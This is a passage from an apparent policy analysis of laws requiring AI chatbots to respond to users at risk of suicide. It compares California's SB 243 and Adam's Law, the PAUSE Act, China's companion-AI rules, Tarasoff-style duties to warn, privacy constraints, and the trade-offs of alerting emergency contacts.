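Wrigley and Hanson argue that an inference that a user may be suicidal counts as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data privacy law, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. Both states heavily restrict the use of such data. An operator in Washington will therefore have to look for signs of suicidal thoughts under one law and handle whatever it infers under the My Health My Data Act.

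The two duties seem compatible when the response is a banner. The software could score a message, show the banner, add one to an anonymous count and delete the score, so the operator would not need to keep a list of people it believed to be suicidal. SB 243 bars operators from including identifying information in their annual reports, and Oregon has a similar rule.

The system is harder to improve and check without keeping data. Developers need real examples to train a classifier, and auditors need real conversations to find the cases it missed. Under US health privacy rules, a company can make records anonymous by removing 18 kinds of identifier, but Wrigley and Hanson point out that this often removes context a model needs to learn from. Having an expert judge the risk of identification instead can preserve more context, but a capable model might then recognise people by their writing style.

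Wrigley and Hanson also cite a Vermont bill, H 814, which would let people withdraw their consent to the use of sensitive data. If many people with suicidal thoughts did so, the remaining data would include less information about the group the classifier most needs to recognise. That loss matters, but it doesn't justify using their conversations without permission. Crisis Text Line lost trust by sharing data in ways that texters had not expected, and people who distrust a chatbot may stop telling it the truth.

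Companies could ask users for permission to include their conversations in safety audits, separately from any permission to train models. Slingshot's audit of Ash, which used only conversations from people who had agreed to this, shows it can work.

### A bill that set a threshold

In 2026, California considered a much stricter rule, the PAUSE Act (AB 1988), which would have made operators interrupt some conversations (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026).

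The bill defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. An operator would have to judge this from context, not from keywords alone. The first such statement would trigger a warning and contact details for 988. A second within 72 hours would pause the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote.

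Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the bill's sponsor, argued that timely human intervention can greatly reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. According to the bill's findings, timed pauses can also interrupt rumination and make people less impulsive. Unlike SB 243, the bill would also have brought in a human every time someone repeated such a statement.

But the moderator would not have to speak to the user, and the bill set no deadline for the review. The original version fixed the pause at 20 minutes, but under the amended version someone could lose access to the chatbot at 1 a.m. and still be waiting the next morning. After the review, the moderator could end the pause, suspend the account or contact somebody, depending on the company's policy.

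A false alarm would also matter far more than one that only triggers a banner, because a novelist who wrote two dark scenes in the first person might have to wait for a reviewer. The health committee relayed feedback that the definition could be too broad and suggested refining it so that low-risk statements would not trigger pauses. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected that such prescriptive rules would keep companies from adapting as guidance and technology changed, and that the bill raised privacy concerns.

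The 20-minute pause seems better than an open-ended one, but no study has tested whether either gets people to call. A chatbot could serve the same purpose by dropping the role-play or other task, showing the 988 buttons and talking only about the person's safety. AB 1988 passed the Assembly, but its author, Gail Pellerin, cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026.

### What a count of referrals measures

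The numbers that California, Washington and Oregon will collect are easy to misread. Under SB 243, the count is of notifications rather than people, so an app that shows one person a banner after each of ten messages may add ten to the count. Claude's banner does not reappear for about two hours, and Gemini's panel stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation, so both might report fewer referrals than an app that shows a new banner more often.

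The threshold also has a large effect on how many referrals a company reports. Suppose a company with a million users moved the hypothetical classifier described earlier from its middle setting to its low one, and each flagged user saw one banner. The company would report 4.5 times as many referrals but reach only 45 more people at risk.

A missed crisis adds nothing to the count, and neither does a conversation with a counsellor. Here are two invented companies, each with 1,000 users at risk:

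| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referral notifications | 6,000 | 900 |
| People at risk who saw one | 800 | 900 |
| People who reached a counsellor | 20 | 120 |

Company A would report more than six times as many referrals, even though Company B missed fewer people and connected six times as many to a counsellor. A notification that lists a closed or foreign helpline might also count as a referral, since SB 243 does not require the operator to check that the user can reach the service.

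Wrigley and Hanson argue that operators will struggle to report accurately because language models miss passive suicidal ideation. An operator can still count its notifications exactly, but it would be a mistake to treat that count as the number of people in crisis. Wrigley and Hanson also worry that too many false reports could overwhelm reporting systems, but under SB 243 each operator files one set of totals a year.

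The referral counts still have some use. If a popular companion app reported almost no referrals, regulators would have good reason to ask why. A sudden drop after an update could mean the banner had stopped working. Regulators would need more information to compare companies or judge whether referrals help.

Operators could also report how many different people saw a banner, how many used its link and how many then reached a counsellor. Crisis lines could supply the last figure as a total, without identifying anyone. But SB 243 limits the annual report to the items it lists, so California would have to amend the law to collect these numbers there. Until then, operators could publish them on their own websites.

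### California's second law

California amended SB 243 in September 2026 with SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law. The amendment keeps the basic referral duty for everyone and replaces the earlier rules for minors (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. An operator must determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections meant for children.

When an operator decides that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar service, or do both. A one-touch panel like Gemini's would probably satisfy the second option, so the law may change little in these cases for companies that already have one.

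The law's default time limits could also affect a handoff. Children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a linked parent changes the setting, and the law makes no explicit exception for a child who reaches the limit during a crisis. Operators should keep the crisis panel available after the chat closes, and ideally let the child finish contacting someone before it closes.

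The law also requires memory of past conversations to be off by default, but it lets operators use information necessary for the child's safety. This exception matters because signs of risk can build up over several conversations. Under another provision, chatbots may not discourage children from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or suitable adult, since such discouragement is one way a companion can prevent a handoff.

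Independent auditors will have to check operators' compliance, with the first audits of existing products due by January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption may cover many companion apps, although the ones Liao and colleagues tested were much less safe than most of the general-purpose chatbots.

### Enforcement and federal action

Of the five states in the table, only New York and California have laws in force. The best-known lawsuits began before either law took effect and are based on older law. Megan Garcia and the Raines, for instance, sued for product liability and negligence. SB 243 still allows such claims because its duties add to those under other laws.

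The penalties vary in how much they would matter to large companies. New York's maximum of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, which would matter to a small app but hardly to OpenAI or Google. Adam's Law allows public prosecutors to seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million.

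Higher penalties could also make companies cautious in ways that harm users. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that providers will restrict anything that creates legal risk, and that people will then take conversations about suicide to places with less support. This concern is reasonable for laws that penalise companies for letting a chatbot discuss suicide at all. A duty to show a crisis line gives companies less reason to restrict these conversations, since the chatbot can show the line and keep talking.

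Federal agencies have so far mostly gathered information. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess and limit harm to children. The inquiry is a study and makes no finding that any of them broke the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* connects the growing federal scrutiny with the safety and transparency rules that states and Congress have proposed.

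The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held an advisory meeting in November 2025 about mental health devices that use generative AI. The advisers could recommend safeguards but not impose them, and the FDA's medical device rules generally do not cover wellness apps that make no medical claims. The distinction between medical devices and wellness apps matters more under Adam's Law, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the chatbot is an FDA-regulated medical device.

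In October 2025, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a chatbot bill to protect children, Biometric Update reported. The United States then had no national rules of this kind, and the White House was trying to stop states from making their own. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and California passed new chatbot laws in the following months.

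## China's human-takeover rule and the duty to alert others

A company can satisfy most of the US state laws by showing a crisis line's number. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a much more demanding rule. If a user of a human-like AI service clearly spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026 without that requirement, but they still require the provider to contact someone on the user's behalf. None of the five US states compared above requires this for adults.

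### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) and invited comments until 25 January 2026. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final version, known as the Interim Measures, on 10 April. The law firm City-Yuwa published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

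| | Draft | Final rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with people | Only services with continuous emotional interaction |
| Response to serious distress | Comfort, encouragement to seek help, and a route to professional help | Comfort and encouragement to seek help |
| Response to a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
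| Who must give a guardian or emergency contact at sign-up | Minors and older people | Every user |

The newsletter article *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) describes the new duty to intervene as softer and notes that the final version removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. But the final rules are stricter about data collection, because providers now have to ask every user for their age and a guardian or emergency contact.

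China's rules also no longer mention professional help, so a provider could apparently comply by comforting the user and messaging a relative, without naming a crisis line. California's SB 243 requires a crisis referral but doesn't require the provider to contact anyone.

The final rules also dropped a worrying provision. The draft required a provider that found a "major safety hazard" in a user to restrict or end that user's service and report to the authorities. This wording was vague, but it could have covered a suicidal person, who would then have lost the chatbot and come to officials' attention. The equivalent article in the final rules concerns hazards in the service, not the user, and contains no duty to report.

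Lawyers disagree about how strict the remaining duty is. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, read it as a duty to contact someone "when necessary". The provision itself has no such qualification, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) treats contact as mandatory. The difference matters most when the emergency contact is part of the danger, because a provider that chose not to contact that person would be relying on the softer reading.

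### The same disclosure in Shanghai

Suppose the man in Fresno lived in Shanghai and told a companion app there that he kept wishing he were dead. The app would have to comfort him and encourage him to seek help. A passive wish probably does not clearly show that he is about to harm himself, so the provider would not have to contact anyone.

If he wrote an hour later that he was going to attempt suicide that night, the provider would have to intervene and promptly contact the person he named at sign-up. The rules don't define "promptly" or require anyone to check that the contact saw the message. Unlike OpenAI's Trusted Contact, they don't require that person to have agreed to the role, so the person might learn of it only when the alert arrives. Because providers generally may not share users' conversations with third parties without explicit consent, a cautious company would leave what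 he wrote out of the alert.

Regulators can fine a provider 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000) if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. New York's maximum penalty would reach the upper figure in two days. Companies have more to fear from regulators' power to order them to stop offering the service and from app stores' duty to act against apps that break the rules.

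Supporting standards could fill in some of the missing detail. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for them in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A deadline for contacting someone and a procedure for cases where a contact is unsafe would be good places to start.

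### What a takeover service would need

The draft asked providers to employ staff in proportion to their product's size and users, but it set no response time, training standard or language requirement. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the takeover requirement "striking and logistically complicated".

A provider must file a safety assessment when its companion app reaches 100,000 monthly users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users clearly raise suicide in a given week. For lack of a better figure, suppose the same share of the companion app's users did so once a month. Staff would then have to take over 150 conversations a month, or about five a day. At 53 minutes each, the average for text conversations with 988, they would take about 130 hours a month.

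One counsellor could handle that workload but couldn't be on duty around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so if each employee is on duty for 35 of them, keeping one counsellor on duty at all times takes five people. The counsellor on duty would be busy about 18% of the time, so if crises came at random, about 18% of people would have to wait. With two counsellors always on duty, only about 1.5% would have to wait, by the standard queueing formula, but the company would need ten employees for five conversations a day.

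Sharing a service would make this much cheaper. Ten such apps would need 100 employees in total if each ran its own service. A joint service with six counsellors on duty would need only 29, and about 1% of users would have to wait. The savings would be smaller if the service had to cover several languages, because each language would need its own counsellors. The service would also need more staff at night if Chinese users follow the pattern Crisis Text Line found.

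The largest apps would struggle with the volume of takeovers. Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). At the same rate, Doubao would need about 517,000 takeovers a month, more than three-quarters of the number of contacts 988 received in September 2025. Handling them would take about 3,000 full-time counsellors working every minute of their shifts.

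These figures hold only if the classifier makes no mistakes. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, staff would take over seven conversations with people not at risk for every one with someone at risk. At the high threshold, most takeovers would be justified, but the classifier would miss a fifth of the people at risk.

Unneeded takeovers would do more harm than unneeded banners. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The chatbot could reduce this risk by asking first and saying who would join and what they could read. If the user agreed and the chatbot stayed until the counsellor answered, the takeover would become a warm handoff, but the draft didn't require the user's agreement or require the chatbot to stay.

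### How Chinese companies responded

No Chinese provider appears to have published an account of running human takeovers or of how often it alerts emergency contacts. The largest companies withdrew the features most likely to bring them under the rules. Just Security reports that Tencent's Yuanbao removed its user-built characters on 30 June, and that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did the same around 15 July. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the change as a suspension of the apps' "AI agent features".

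Doubao and Qwen gave users about ten days' notice, much less than the four weeks Character.AI gave teenagers. Some people lost characters modelled on dead relatives or partners. Losing one could be hard on someone at risk, and it happened just as the duty to respond to a crisis took effect.

The general assistants remain available, and people may confide in them whether or not they offer characters. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, pasted a prompt into ChatGPT to make it act as her therapist. The rules exclude tools for work, study and answering questions as long as they do not involve continuous emotional interaction, so it is unclear whether a Chinese assistant used in this way would have to alert anyone.

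ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the company "may" require age verification. It also found that children can get around identity checks by registering with an adult's details. If one of these children were in crisis, the provider would have the wrong age and possibly the wrong contact.

### Tarasoff and threats to other people

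American law also has a duty to alert others, but that duty protects people from someone else's violence. The California Supreme Court established it in 1976 in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

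Her parents sued. In 1974, the court ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn her. After rehearing the case, it replaced this with a broader duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else.

The duty depends on a professional relationship. Under US common law, people generally have no duty to control what someone else does or to warn those in danger, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court decided that treating a patient creates such a relationship. The campus police knew about the threat, but the court held that they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff and therefore no duty to warn her.

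California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states require therapists to act, while others only permit it. The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty in 1999.

### Why suicide is treated differently

Two years after *Tarasoff*, a California appeals court declined to extend it to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson*, parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them that their daughter was suicidal. The court held that *Tarasoff* required a therapist to break confidentiality only to prevent violence against others. When the only danger is to the patient, privacy matters more, partly because patients must be able to speak freely for treatment to work.

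Clinicians must still use reasonable care in assessing and treating suicidal patients, which may include arranging a hospital stay. A hospital that has custody of a patient has a stronger duty to keep them safe. US health privacy rules also allow but do not require clinicians to tell a relative or someone else who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat, including a threat to the patient's own life.

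*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) may be the closest precedent for a chatbot. A young man died by suicide after receiving counselling from his church's pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. The California Supreme Court ruled that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty. It was concerned that liability would discourage people from offering help, and it stressed that the relationship was voluntary and non-commercial. SB 243 now requires companion chatbots to refer users in crisis to help.

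### Whether a chatbot company should have a similar duty

A chatbot company, like a therapist, may be the only party that knows of the danger. It also runs a business and designs the product that encourages people to confide, unlike the pastors in *Nally*. Some companies already employ reviewers who read flagged conversations. Once a trained reviewer has concluded that someone is about to die, the fact that the company is not a clinic seems a poor reason to do nothing.

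But the company knows much less than a therapist does. It often doesn't know who the user is, and it can't easily tell a real plan from fiction. It would also be making this judgment about millions of people, whereas a therapist may have a few dozen patients. Under *Tarasoff*, a therapist has to act on a danger they recognised, or should have recognised by the standards of their profession. Chatbot makers have no comparable profession whose standards a court could apply.

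A duty that began only after human review would avoid part of this problem, but it would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they could not be liable for what no employee had read. Lawmakers would have to also require some review, or base the duty on what the company should have noticed.

Families may be able to sue without relying on *Tarasoff*. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Conway found a duty of care under the broader rule about creating a foreseeable risk, without relying on a professional relationship. Companies' policies more closely follow the older distinction between threats to others and risk of suicide. OpenAI refers imminent threats against others to the police but has not described a similar policy for adults at risk of suicide.

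Extending *Tarasoff* to threats against other people would be easier to justify than extending it to suicide, because the potential victim has not chosen to confide in anyone and cannot protect themselves without a warning. A suicidal user is already in the conversation, so the company can ask them what help they would accept.

### Contact without consent

Requiring chatbot operators to alert others could help people whom referrals don't reach. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told no one except ChatGPT about her agony. An alert might not have changed what happened, but it would at least have informed her parents, who were living with her and wanted to help.

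In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compared China's draft with the New York and California laws. In Xin's account, American law leaves a user's relationship with a chatbot to individual choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect them through their social ties. Xin later told Legal Affairs Reference that balancing autonomy against protection remains a key question for the new system (*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026).

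Alerting a guardian or emergency contact is not always safe. A teenager's guardian may be the person hurting them, and an adult's emergency contact may be a partner they are trying to leave. Even without a transcript, an alert reveals that the person has confided in a chatbot about suicide. China's rules give extra protection to children and older people, but in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and want regulators to consider people's mental state too. That could direct more care to adults in crisis, but companies would have to infer even more about them.

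An alert can also lead to a police visit. China's rules don't tell providers to call the police, but a relative in another city may see no other way to check on the person. A visit could put people in more danger if police have hurt or threatened them before.

A duty to alert others may do the most harm to people who stop talking because of it. Fear of the police was one of the most common reasons Koko's users gave for avoiding crisis services, and about a fifth of the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were afraid of what would happen if they told a professional. The history of *Tarasoff* offers some indirect evidence. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients became less open or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single statistical study of violence, so it can only suggest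 what might happen with suicide.

The trade-off can be written down. Let b be the share of people who disclose suicidal thoughts and whom an ordinary referral helps. Let c be the share helped when the company also alerts someone, after subtracting those the alert harms. Let d be the share who would stop disclosing because of the rule. Compulsory contact helps more people overall only if:

c × (1 − d) > b, or d < 1 − b/c

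If referrals alone help 10% of people who speak up and alerts raise this to 15%, the rule does more good than harm unless it deters more than a third of the people who would otherwise have spoken. If alerts raise it only to 11%, deterring about one in eleven would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured any of these shares for a chatbot. China's providers could start by publishing how many alerts they send, how often the contacts respond, and whether explicit mentions of suicide fell after 15 July.

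Until such figures exist, requiring companies to ask for a contact seems better than requiring users to give one. Users could decline or choose a crisis service instead of a relative, and could change their answer if a relationship became unsafe. If a user appeared to be at imminent risk, a trained person would talk to them before alerting anyone, and would alert someone against the user's wishes only if that conversation suggested the user would otherwise die. This rule would still miss some people who hide their distress from everyone, and it would need the round-the-clock staff that China's regulator decided not to require.
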